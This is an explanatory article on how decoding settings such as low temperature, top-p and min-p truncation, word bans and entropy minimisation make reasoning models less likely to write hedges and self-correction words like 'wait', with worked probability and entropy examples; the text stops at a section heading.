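# Suppression of hedging and self-correction by uncertainty-reducing decoding

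## Token probabilities, entropy and the words that express doubt

A large language model writes text one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks one. Some decoders make the output shorter or more certain by shifting probability towards the likeliest tokens or by blocking particular words, such as "wait", "maybe" and "however". Models also use these words when they recheck a step or indicate that an answer may be wrong, so suppressing them may also remove corrections and warnings.

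Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, give an example of a model expressing doubt and correcting itself. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on reasoning examples full of expressed doubt. Then they gave it a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition: find the smallest sphere that can hold any rectangular box with surface area 54 and volume 23. The model tried to minimize the box's diagonal. It found two candidate boxes, with squared diagonals of about 41.06 and 32.70, and noted that the second was smaller. Then it wrote, "Wait, wait a second! I think I made a critical mistake here." The sphere has to hold every such box, including the one with the longest diagonal, so the model switched to the larger value and got the right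 answer.

If the decoder had given "Wait" a probability of zero at that point, the model might have made the same correction after "hold on", or it might have carried on and reported a sphere that is too small, in the same assured tone. The example doesn't show whether the correction would have survived or, if it hadn't, whether a reader could tell from the output. Without the fine-tuning, the same model kept returning to one algebraic identity for at least 245 numbered steps, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of "Wait", because the training changed far more than the model's use of a single word.

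### From scores to words

The pieces are called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. For each token the model computes a raw score, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a decoder setting. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example of a customer-service program whose next token stands for one of four actions. The actions, with their logits and their probabilities at T = 1, are looking up the order (2.5, 63.7%), escalating the case (1.35, 20.2%), asking a clarifying question (1.0, 14.2%) and denying the request (−1.0, 1.9%).

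A greedy decoder always takes the most likely token, so this program would always look up the order. A sampling decoder draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and would escalate about one case in five. Either way, the decoder adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text. A single token such as "Wait" can therefore affect every later probability.

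Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Setting T = 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling. In the toy case, this increases the probability of looking up the order to 86.9% and reduces escalation to 8.7% and the clarifying question to 4.3%. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. At T = 2, the gaps narrow and the probability of escalation rises to 25.5%.

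Sharpening is any change that moves probability towards the tokens that are already most likely. A temperature below 1 does this, as do top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A logit intervention instead changes the scores of specific tokens, whatever their rank, before the decoder picks a token. The extreme case is a ban, which sets a token's logit so low that its probability is practically zero, and the probabilities of the other tokens rise to make up the difference. Sharpening makes "Wait" rarer where it was a minority option, whereas a ban removes it even where it was the most likely token.

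Outsiders often cannot change these settings. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), several leading models now accept only the default sampling settings, and the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose what their own chat products use. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, reports using a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, both of which mildly sharpen the distribution. Open-weight models are therefore better for testing how a decoder affects words of doubt.

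### Token entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For the next token it is

H = −Σ p log p

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Two invented cases, each with four possible tokens, show how entropy is calculated. After "17 × 3 =", a model might give "51" a probability of 0.97 and three other tokens 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.97 × 0.030 + 3 × 0.01 × 4.605, or about 0.17 nats. At the start of a new sentence, the same model might give "So" 0.4, "Wait" 0.3, "Now" 0.2 and "Then" 0.1. The four terms are 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, and they add up to 1.28 nats, close to the maximum for four options, log 4 = 1.39. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely tokens, which is about 1.2 in the first case and 3.6 in the second.

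Sharpening lowers the entropy. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case, it falls from 0.96 nats at T = 1 to 0.48 at T = 0.5. The model's logits are the same at both temperatures, so the drop comes from the decoder, and what the model computed about the options has not changed.

### Reasoning models and overthinking

A reasoning model writes out its working, called the reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained by reinforcement learning. The model made many attempts at mathematics, coding and logic problems, and training strengthened whatever led to reward. The model was rewarded for a correct final answer and for putting the working and the answer in separate pairs of tags, regardless of what the working contained. During training, its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, its responses grew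 steadily longer, and at one point its use of "wait" in passages of reflection suddenly increased. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark places where the model reconsiders something it has written.

Long reasoning traces take time and money. OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response, and bills these as output tokens. Much of this text seems to be unnecessary, a problem researchers call overthinking. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines it as extra thought tokens that don't improve performance. *Don't Overthink It*, a survey by Yue, Du and colleagues (2025), describes two forms. Models write out a full chain of reasoning for questions like "What is 2 + 3?", and they get caught in loops of self-doubt, repeatedly checking a result that was already correct.

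*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) counted an average of 106 "thinking tokens" per response across 6,023 responses. "Wait", which can express doubt, made up 37% of them and appeared more than once in 96% of the responses. The paper concludes that these tokens are not necessary for effective reasoning. Such conclusions led to the word bans discussed later.

Some of the evidence against long traces is weaker than it looks. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy first rises with trace length and then falls, and that wrong answers often come with longer traces than right ones. But hard problems produce both long traces and wrong answers, so the second pattern would appear even if length did no harm. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) provides good, more direct evidence of waste. It compares each full trace with the shortest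 opening stretch from which the model could already give the correct answer, and finds that models continue far beyond that point, especially in mathematics. However, identifying that point requires an answer key, which a model doesn't have while it is writing, so some checking that looks pointless afterwards is needed to catch the errors that do occur.

### Three kinds of words of doubt, and who can see them

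"Words of doubt" is an umbrella term for three things that do different jobs.

| Kind | What it does | Examples | Where it usually appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction marker | Opens a re-check or a change of course | "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" | Reasoning trace |
| Hedge | Weakens a claim | "perhaps", "maybe", "might" | Trace and final answer |
| Caveat | Warns that the answer may be wrong or incomplete | "I could not confirm the last figure" | Final answer |

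The boundaries between these categories are loose, because the same word can serve several functions or none. "Wait, maybe I need to think again" begins with a marker ("wait") and a hedge ("maybe"), while the "might" in "a customer might order two" expresses no doubt about the reasoning. Kim and colleagues studied the phrases four open-weight reasoning models used to question their own mathematics when no visible contradiction had prompted them. "Wait" occurred in 73.0% of the cases, "maybe" in 32.9%, "hmm" in 8.3% and "perhaps" in 8.2%. A word list therefore catches much of the doubt, along with some false hits. Caveats are harder to catch this way, because a sentence can give a warning without using any word on the list.

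People who run an open-weight model can read these words in the full trace, but customers of the big commercial services mostly cannot. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but recent models return no thinking text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and supplies a summary only on request, and Google does much the same for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models. All three companies charge for the full trace, not just the text they return. However, in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks companies that host gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to return the raw trace unless the customer opts out.

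A summary of the reasoning keeps the main ideas and would naturally leave out a hesitation that came to nothing. A missing "wait" in the trace therefore makes no visible difference to most users of commercial chatbots unless it changes the answer. They rely on the hedges and caveats in the final answer. The vendor's own programs can still read the trace, so losing words like this affects them more.

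### Four things that are easy to confuse

When someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, its first token might be "The", "Canberra" or "It", each with a fair probability. Token entropy is therefore high at that position, but the uncertainty is only about how to phrase the reply.

Uncertainty about the answer is how widely the model's probability is spread across possible answers. If 60 of the replies name Canberra and 40 name Sydney, the model is uncertain about the answer, even if each reply reads smoothly. In a long trace, this uncertainty changes as the model works. Kim and colleagues write it as H(Y | s), the entropy of the final answer Y given the text so far, s. The formula is the same as for token entropy, but it uses the probabilities of whole answers, which can't be read directly from a single step.

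Expressed doubt is doubt that the model writes out, as in "I think it is Sydney, but I am not sure." A written "Wait, is that correct?" changes the text that everything afterwards builds on. Kim and colleagues go further and argue that unwritten doubt has no effect on what follows, because each new token depends only on the tokens already written. This claim is too strong because, as Hydari and Iqbal explain, a model computes each token from internal vectors that draw on earlier positions in the text, so a trace of an unwritten assessment can reach later steps.

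The actual chance of error is the share of comparable questions the model gets wrong. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital every time has no uncertainty about the answer and expresses no doubt, but it is always wrong. The probabilities come from patterns in text, so a high probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it.

The four are often correlated, and when they are, a word of doubt is a useful warning. But the correlation can be weak. Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge 320 responses from the same four reasoning models, each containing a doubt that no visible error had triggered. On average, 24.4% of the doubts came when the reasoning had gone wrong, ranging from 37.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B down to 15.8% for Qwen3-14B. About three in four of these doubts therefore questioned sound reasoning, which is the argument for suppressing them. The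 rest fell on errors that nothing else in the text had exposed, and a word ban would suppress both kinds alike.

### Calibration, AUROC and escalation

Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer. The score may come from the token probabilities, or the model may output it in words or as a percentage (verbalised confidence). Such a score can be good in two separate ways.

The first is calibration, the agreement between confidence and the rate of correct answers. If a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 90 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

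The second is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In a hypothetical set of five answers, three are correct, with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and two are wrong, with scores of 0.80 and 0.60. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Calibration is poor because the average confidence is 79% but only 60% of the answers are right. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.83 but turn overconfidence into underconfidence.

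Suppose a monitor, a program that uses a model's output or probabilities to judge whether to trust an answer, escalates every answer with a score below 0.75, passing it to a person, a stronger model or a further check. On these five answers, it catches one of the two errors and escalates one correct answer unnecessarily. It misses the wrong answer at 0.80. If all five answers had 99% confidence instead, all six pairs would be ties, the AUROC would drop to 0.5, and the monitor would escalate nothing, although the model would be wrong just as often.

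## Why words of doubt often appear where the model is uncertain

Lowering the temperature changes little where one token is nearly certain, but it can change a lot where several are plausible. Its effect on words of doubt therefore depends on where they appear. Researchers who recorded token entropy along whole reasoning traces found that words such as "wait" and "however" tend to appear at these high-entropy positions. Many words that express no doubt appear there too, so high entropy is weak evidence that the model was about to question its work.

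### Which words come with high entropy

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, at a temperature of 1, and computed the entropy of the next-token distribution at more than a million positions. At about half of them (50.64%), the entropy was below 0.01 nats, so the next token was nearly certain. Only 20% were above 0.672 nats. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats, so at these positions the model was roughly that uncertain or more.

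For each token, they averaged the entropy over the positions where the model wrote it, leaving out rare tokens. The 100 tokens with the highest averages included "wait", "however" and "unless". They also included "thus", "also", "since" and "because", and words that set up a derivation, such as "suppose" and "assume". Word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas had the lowest averages. The high-entropy positions seem to matter for accuracy, since lowering the temperature only there hurt the model's scores more than lowering it only at the other positions.

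Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger count, reported in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*. They analysed 45.9 million tokens across seven datasets from three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), which are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy, and the most common words among the 20% with the highest entropy were mainly transition words. However, the word count included only complete English words, so it excluded numbers, symbols and word fragments.

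In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the closest link between high entropy and words of doubt. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and marked the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy in each trace. To filter out isolated spikes, they kept a stretch only if most tokens in a five-token window qualified. The most common words in these stretches included "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems", along with "wait", "check" and "hold". They interpreted the pattern as cycles of hesitation and self-correction, then tested how much of the trace after such points was needed.

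The two word lists measure different things. Jiang and colleagues counted how often each word appeared in the top 5%, and a word that is common everywhere will also be common there. Every trace also has a top 5%, even one in which the model was fairly sure throughout. Wang, Yu and colleagues avoided the first problem by averaging the entropy for each word, and "wait" still ranked near the top. The association is therefore probably real, at least for these models on mathematics.

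Part of the reason may be the position of these words in a sentence. After finishing a step, a model can continue, draw a conclusion, check the result or try another method, and the first word of the next sentence often determines which it does. In the middle of a word or formula, there is usually only one sensible continuation. This would explain why entropy is high at "thus" and "since" as well as at "wait". It would also mean that the entropy at "wait" mostly reflects the choice of what to do next, whether or not the previous step contained an error.

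### Connectives, synonyms and real decision points

Other word lists support this reading. *HTPO* (2026) lists "hence", "therefore" and "because" among the words with the highest entropy, along with "however" and "unless". *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives "since", "therefore" and "thus" as examples, none of which expresses doubt. *ARES* (2025), a training method for models that handle both images and text, counts a token as high-entropy only if it is in the top 5% and also on a list of reasoning words selected with the help of a GPT model. The second condition suggests that entropy alone is not enough to find the turning points in a trace.

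Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the overlap directly in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*. They looked for planning tokens, the parts of a trace that steer the solution, as in "let's try a different approach" or "but the problem mentions that". They extracted three- to five-word phrases from successful solutions, grouped phrases with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that occurred in the most solutions. They counted every token inside these phrases as a planning token.

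Most planning tokens were in the top 30% by entropy, but planning phrases are rare, so fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, 300 would have high entropy, and fewer than 30 of those would belong to a planning phrase. Many of the other high-entropy tokens reflected a choice of wording or a calculation detail that didn't change the plan.

The 10% figure is not an estimate for words of doubt, because the list of phrases it is based on excludes a lone "Hmm" as too short and includes confident deductions such as "we can use the fact that". Wang, Xu and colleagues describe the list as precise rather than complete, so it may also miss some real turning points.

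Synonyms account for some of the false alarms. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), Pang, Cao and Luo give the example of a model divided between "company" and "company's". To screen out such cases, they tested whether a different token would change the outcome:

1. Take the five positions with the highest entropy in a response.
2. At each one, replace the chosen token with each of the three likeliest alternatives in turn.
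3. Let the model write ten continuations from each replacement, at a temperature of 0.7.
4. Call the position a decision point if, for at least one replacement, more than half of the continuations end in a different final answer.

This takes up to 150 continuations per response, far too many for routine use, but it measures something for which entropy is only indirect evidence. Pang and colleagues applied it to versions of Qwen3-8B that judged whether two figures in company filings referred to the same fact. One version was trained on worked explanations by human annotators and then with reinforcement learning. Its decision points were often words that bear on the task, such as "different", "not" and "annual". In a version trained with reinforcement learning alone, and in another given the explanations as hints, the decision points were more often "but", "if", "because" and "possible".

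So the same word can decide the answer in one model and matter much less in another, even when both started from the same weights. But the experiment differs quite a bit from long mathematical reasoning, because the task has only two possible answers and the responses were at most 1,024 tokens long, which leaves little room to recover from a mistake.

There is no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks in the reasoning or only uncertainty, according to *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (Candussio, Scalena and colleagues, 2026). In one study it cites, discarding such tokens could improve accuracy. In another, reducing sustained peaks of entropy helped on easier problems but substantially hurt performance on harder ones.

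### Three choices inside one number

Some of this confusion may arise because a single entropy value combines several choices. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) separate these choices in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* They group punctuation, line breaks and other formatting with 71 connectives, which include "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "perhaps" but also "so", "therefore" and "first". They count every other token as content, including numbers, mathematical symbols and ordinary words such as "the".

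Let s be the total probability of all the tokens on the list. The entropy of the position is then exactly

H = H_b(s) + s·H_S + (1 − s)·H_C

The first term, H_b(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s), is the uncertainty about whether a connective or content comes next. H_S is the entropy among the connectives, given that one comes next, and H_C is the same for content. Each is weighted by the probability of its case.

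Suppose a model has nearly finished a sum and gives "Wait" and "So" a probability of 0.3 each, "12" 0.36 and "7" 0.04. The choice between a connective and a number, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, contributes 0.67 nats of entropy. The even choice between "Wait" and "So" adds 0.6 × 0.693, or 0.42. If the model writes a number, it will choose "12" nine times out of ten, so that choice adds only 0.4 × 0.325, or 0.13. The total is 1.22 nats, which makes the position look very uncertain even though there is little uncertainty about the number.

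Papamichalis and Ruane constructed two positions to show that this can reverse a ranking:

| Contribution to the entropy, in nats | After a finished step | In mid-calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Connective or content | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Which connective | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Which content | 0.04 | 1.32 |
| Total | 1.54 | 1.45 |

The first position has higher total entropy than the second. But if the next token is content, the uncertainty about it is 0.08 nats at the first position and 1.34 nats at the second, about 16 times as much. A method that looks for high total entropy would pick the first position, where the model was choosing between "Wait" and "So", over the second, where it was unsure what to calculate.

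When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved MATH-500 problems, its average entropy was 0.45 nats. About 19% of this came from whether to write a connective or content, another 19% from which connective to write, and 61% from which content to write. In the top fifth of positions by entropy, the first two parts together exceeded the third 39% of the time. The model wrote a connective from the list at only 33% of these positions, even though connectives may have the highest average entropy of any words.

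This casts some doubt on Guan and colleagues' use of average entropy as a rough count of transition words. If the larger models resemble this one, most of that average comes from other choices.

Training may also matter. When several models processed the same worked solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, connectives dominated 0 to 3% of the top positions for GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which are older and have no special training in reasoning. The share was 21% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 28% for the mathematical version of that model and 41% for the version trained on R1's output. These published models may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that imitating reasoning traces caused the increase, but it suggests that results from ordinary language models may not carry over to reasoning models.

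All the models in the audit had 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the shares depend heavily on the word list. When Papamichalis and Ruane added 81 function words, such as articles and prepositions, to the list, the share of entropy from content in the distilled model's GSM8K solutions fell from 62% to 31%. The main figures also don't separate words of doubt from other words, because "wait" is in the same group as "therefore" and the full stop.

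The choice of connective can determine the answer, so the content term is not all that matters. In a toy example from the same paper, a model writes "Wait" or "So" with equal probability, then always writes "a" after "Wait" and "b" after "So". Given the earlier text, there is no uncertainty about content at either step, yet the final answer is equally likely to be "a" or "b".

An experiment on the distilled 1.5B model tested for this effect by swapping in different connectives and comparing the first content token that followed. The connective carried 0.81 nats of information about that token, more than the 0.69 nats in a fair coin flip. Some of this could be grammar, since "the" may be more likely after "therefore" than after "wait". The test covers only the first content token, so it shows that the connectives influence the text after them, but not how often they change an answer.

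### The entropy of a position and the probability of "Wait"

Wang, Yu and colleagues point out that entropy is a property of a position rather than a word. The model may write "Wait" at a position with high entropy in one paragraph and at one with low entropy in the next. The probability of the word itself is a separate quantity, often expressed as surprisal, −log p. When a decoder samples at a temperature of 1, the average surprisal at a position equals its entropy, but a single token's surprisal can be far from that average. At a position with an entropy of 1.28 nats, the most likely token might have a surprisal of 0.92 and the least likely 2.30.

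This matters because the effect of sharpening on a token depends on how the token ranks against the other candidates. The cases below reuse the two invented sets of probabilities from the earlier entropy examples, with "Wait" in a different place each time.

| Probability of "Wait" at T = 1 | Entropy | At T = 0.5 | Greedy decoding | Ban on "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, third of four options | 1.28 nats | 13% | Never writes it | Never writes it |
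| 40%, first of four options | 1.28 nats | 53% | Always writes it | Never writes it |
| 97%, nearly certain | 0.17 nats | Almost 100% | Always writes it | Never writes it |

The first two positions have identical entropy, yet sharpening makes "Wait" rarer at one and more common at the other. At the third, where a model might have just run into a contradiction, sharpening hardly matters, but banning "Wait" forces the decoder to take a token the model gave a 1% probability. Papamichalis and Ruane report that reasoning models do put practically all the probability on the broader group of connectives and formatting tokens at 1 to 3% of positions, although some of those tokens will be line breaks or full stops.

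The published word lists can't show how common each case is for "wait", because an average entropy of 1.3 nats could come from positions that all have moderate entropy or from a mixture of very low and very high values. The lists also cover only the tokens that the model wrote. If "Wait" had a probability of 20% at some position but the decoder picked "So", that position counts towards the average for "so", not the one for "wait".

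## How sharpening changes the chance of a word of doubt

Because sharpening favours the likeliest tokens, whatever they mean, the same setting can remove "Wait" from one trace and fill another with it.

### Temperature

The rule that temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T follows from the softmax formula. Softmax at T = 1 means that exp(zᵢ) = pᵢZ, where Z is the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. Dividing each logit by T raises exp(zᵢ) to the power 1/T, which gives pᵢ^(1/T) × Z^(1/T). The second factor is the same for every token and cancels when softmax divides by the total:

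pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a model has just finished a step and gives "So" a probability of 0.50, "Wait" 0.30 and "Perhaps" 0.20. The odds of "So" against "Wait" are 5 to 3. At T = 0.5 they become 25 to 9, and at T = 0.25 they become 625 to 81.

| Temperature | "So" | "Wait" | "Perhaps" | Entropy (nats) | At least one word of doubt in ten positions | Average number in ten positions |
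|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.03 | 99.9% | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.237 | 0.105 | 0.85 | 98.5% | 3.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.866 | 0.112 | 0.022 | 0.45 | 76% | 1.3 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The last two columns assume ten independent positions with these probabilities. At T = 0.5, the decoder writes "So" at all ten with a probability of 0.658¹⁰, or 1.5%. Nearly every trace therefore still contains a word of doubt, but the average number of such words per trace has fallen by about a third. A test that only checks whether a trace contains one would miss most of the change.

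Positions in a real trace are not independent. If the decoder writes "So" after a mistake, the model may reach a contradiction a few lines later and give "Wait" a much higher probability there. The table shows how the mechanism works at one position and doesn't predict what happens over a whole trace.

As the temperature starts to fall below 1, a token gains probability if its surprisal, −log p, is lower than the entropy of the position, and loses probability if it is higher. Here the entropy is 1.03 nats, and the surprisals are 0.69 for "So", 1.20 for "Wait" and 1.61 for "Perhaps", so only "So" gains. But a close runner-up can also gain at first. If "So" has probability 0.40, "Wait" has 0.35 and five other tokens have 0.05 each, "Wait" rises to 0.42 at T = 0.5 because the five rare tokens lose most of their probability. It falls back to 0.37 at T = 0.25, and greedy decoding never picks it.

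### Synonyms

A model can express the same doubt in many ways, and sharpening acts on the probability of each word separately. Suppose that after "The answer", a model gives "is" a probability of 0.40 and "may", "might", "could" and "seems" 0.15 each, so the chance of a hedge is 0.60. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares each probability before renormalizing. "Is" then has a weight of 0.16 and the four hedges together have 4 × 0.0225 = 0.09, so the chance of a hedge drops to 0.36. It drops to 0.07 at T = 0.25 and to zero under greedy decoding.

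If the model had a single hedge with a probability of 0.60, the same temperature of 0.5 would raise it to 0.69. Splitting that hedge into four equally likely ones divides their combined weight, before normalization, by four at that temperature. Sharpening can therefore turn a sentence that would probably have been hedged into a flat assertion, because English has many words for hedging and the probability of a hedge is split among them, while the probability of asserting is concentrated on "is".

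Capitalization and punctuation have a similar effect. "Wait", "wait" and "Wait," can be different tokens, depending on the tokenizer, so even one word's probability may be divided among several competing tokens.

### When "Wait" is the likeliest token

Sharpening makes "Wait" more common where it is already the most likely token. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) give an example from OLMo-3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They sampled solutions to MATH-500 problems from a 7-billion-parameter base model and from a version trained further with reinforcement learning, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response.

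| Uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens | T = 1.0 | T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B base | About 5 | 5.1 |
| Final reinforcement-learning checkpoint | About 12 | 76.5 |

At the lower temperature, about one in 13 of the trained model's tokens was "wait", assuming each use took one token. The base model's rate hardly changed, which may mean that the word became less likely at some positions and more likely at others.

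The figure of 76.5 probably doesn't describe a typical solution. At T = 0.6, 29.1% of the trained model's responses hit the length limit, compared with 17.8% of the base model's. The rate is per generated token, so long responses affect it more, and a minority that keep repeating "Wait" could account for much of the rise. The trained model was prone to this even at T = 1.0, where about 21% of its uses of the word continued a chain such as "Wait, wait", compared with 12% in the base model. Kou and colleagues compare rates only between checkpoints sampled with the same settings, a sensible precaution whenever "wait" counts are used to compare models.

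Greedy decoding doesn't remove "wait" from these models either. Under greedy decoding, the model trained with 400 steps of reinforcement learning wrote "wait" about 1.55 times as often per token as the base model, so the word must have been the top choice at some positions in both.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, offer an explanation for how going back over earlier steps could become a model's top choice. Training text might show a writer taking the right next step 70% of the time and going back 30% of the time. If the model can't tell the right step from four others, its best fit to the text is to give each of the five a probability of 0.14. Going back still has a probability of 0.30, so it is the most likely single option. By the temperature formula, its probability rises to 0.48 at T = 0.5 and 0.81 at T = 0.25, and greedy decoding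 chooses it every time. The arithmetic is the same as for the hedges, except that here the probability is split among the ways forward.

They also measured how often models loop. They gave open reasoning models the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram at least 20 times. Every reasoning model looped at low temperature and looped less as the temperature rose. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%. The smaller model's rate was 51% on hard problems and 13% on easy ones.

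Not all of these loops involve doubt. In one example, the small model kept restating a fact about the problem. In another, it repeatedly made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction and restarted its analysis. Pipis and colleagues did not count "wait", so their results support the mechanism without showing that it caused the OLMo-3 figure. Model providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to avoid loops, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). The OLMo-3 result shows that 0.6 can still be too low for some models.

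### Top-p and min-p truncation

Truncation removes the less likely tokens before the decoder samples. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With "So" at 0.50, "Wait" at 0.30 and "Perhaps" at 0.20, a top-p of 0.95 keeps all three, because the first two add up to only 0.80. A top-p of 0.75 removes "Perhaps", and "Wait" rises from 0.30 to 0.375. A top-p of 0.5 leaves only "So". Lowering the temperature first can make the same top-p remove more tokens. After a temperature of 0.25, "So" and "Wait" have a total probability of 0.978, so a top-p of 0.95 removes "Perhaps".

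Min-p multiplies the probability of the most likely token by a chosen fraction and discards every token whose probability is below the result. In this example, a fraction of 0.1 gives a cutoff of 0.05, which keeps all three tokens. A fraction of 0.5 raises the cutoff to 0.25, which removes "Perhaps".

Min-p can remove a whole group of synonyms at once. In the example with "is" at 0.40 and four hedges at 0.15 each, a min-p fraction of 0.4 sets the cutoff at 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16. This removes all four hedges, so the decoder always writes "is". A top-p of 0.8 keeps "is" and three of the hedges. The hedges' combined probability is then 0.53, slightly below the original 0.60.

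Both rules also remove words of doubt at positions where the model gives another token nearly all the probability. Suppose a long trace has 200 positions at which one token has a probability of 0.97 and "Wait" has 0.01. Plain sampling at T = 1 would write "Wait" at two of them on average, and at least once in 87% of traces. A top-p of 0.95 keeps only the top token, so "Wait" never appears at these positions. Most of the rechecks this prevents would have been unnecessary, but it also removes the small chance that the model would recheck a confident mistake.

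### EM-INF: lowering the entropy directly

Temperature changes the entropy indirectly. EM-INF, a method from Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, treats the entropy itself as the quantity to minimize. At each token:

1. The model computes its logits as usual.
2. The decoder computes the entropy H of the resulting probabilities. If H is above a floor δ, it adjusts the logits by gradient descent to lower H. Values of δ between 0.1 and 0.5 worked best.
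3. It repeats this for 5 to 15 steps, without changing the model's weights.
4. It samples a token from the adjusted probabilities.

Each step changes a logit by

zᵢ → zᵢ + η pᵢ (log pᵢ + H)

where η is the step size. The bracket is positive when a token's surprisal is below the entropy, which is the same condition that decides whether a token starts to gain when the temperature falls. In the three-word example, one step with η = 1 raises the logit of "So" by 0.17 and lowers those of "Wait" and "Perhaps" by 0.05 and 0.12. "So" goes from 0.50 to 0.56, and the entropy drops from 1.03 to 0.98 nats.

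The factor pᵢ makes this different from temperature. The logits of very rare tokens hardly change, and those of moderately unlikely tokens fall the most. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the order of the tokens below the top one can change, whereas temperature always preserves it. However, their proof allows the step size η to be as large as necessary. With very small steps, two tokens could never swap places, because they would receive equal changes once their logits were equal. The top token stays on top in either case, so EM-INF can't move "Wait" from second place to first.

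The floor limits the method to uncertain positions, which are also where words of doubt tend to appear. Agarwal and colleagues report modest gains in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.5% to 42.0% with EM-INF and to 43.3% with adaptive temperature, a simpler baseline that lowers the temperature until the entropy reaches a target. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average rose from 19.6% to 21.7% with EM-INF and to 23.1% with adaptive temperature. On the main problems of SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct went from 4.6% to 10.7%, a gain of about four problems out of the 65 in the test set. GPT-4o scored 9.2%.

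These results provide little evidence about whether suppressing doubt does harm. The baseline in the mathematics tests already used a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, so any loss of hedges from sharpening had probably already happened. The models were also ordinary instruction-following models, not reasoning models. Kou and colleagues found practically no "wait" in the output of Qwen2.5 models that had not been trained on reasoning traces, so there may have been very few such words to lose. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how often words of doubt appeared. Their closest evidence is a single programming example in which EM-INF produced correct code where the ordinary decoder failed, but left out explanatory comments.

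### Minimal Test-Time Intervention

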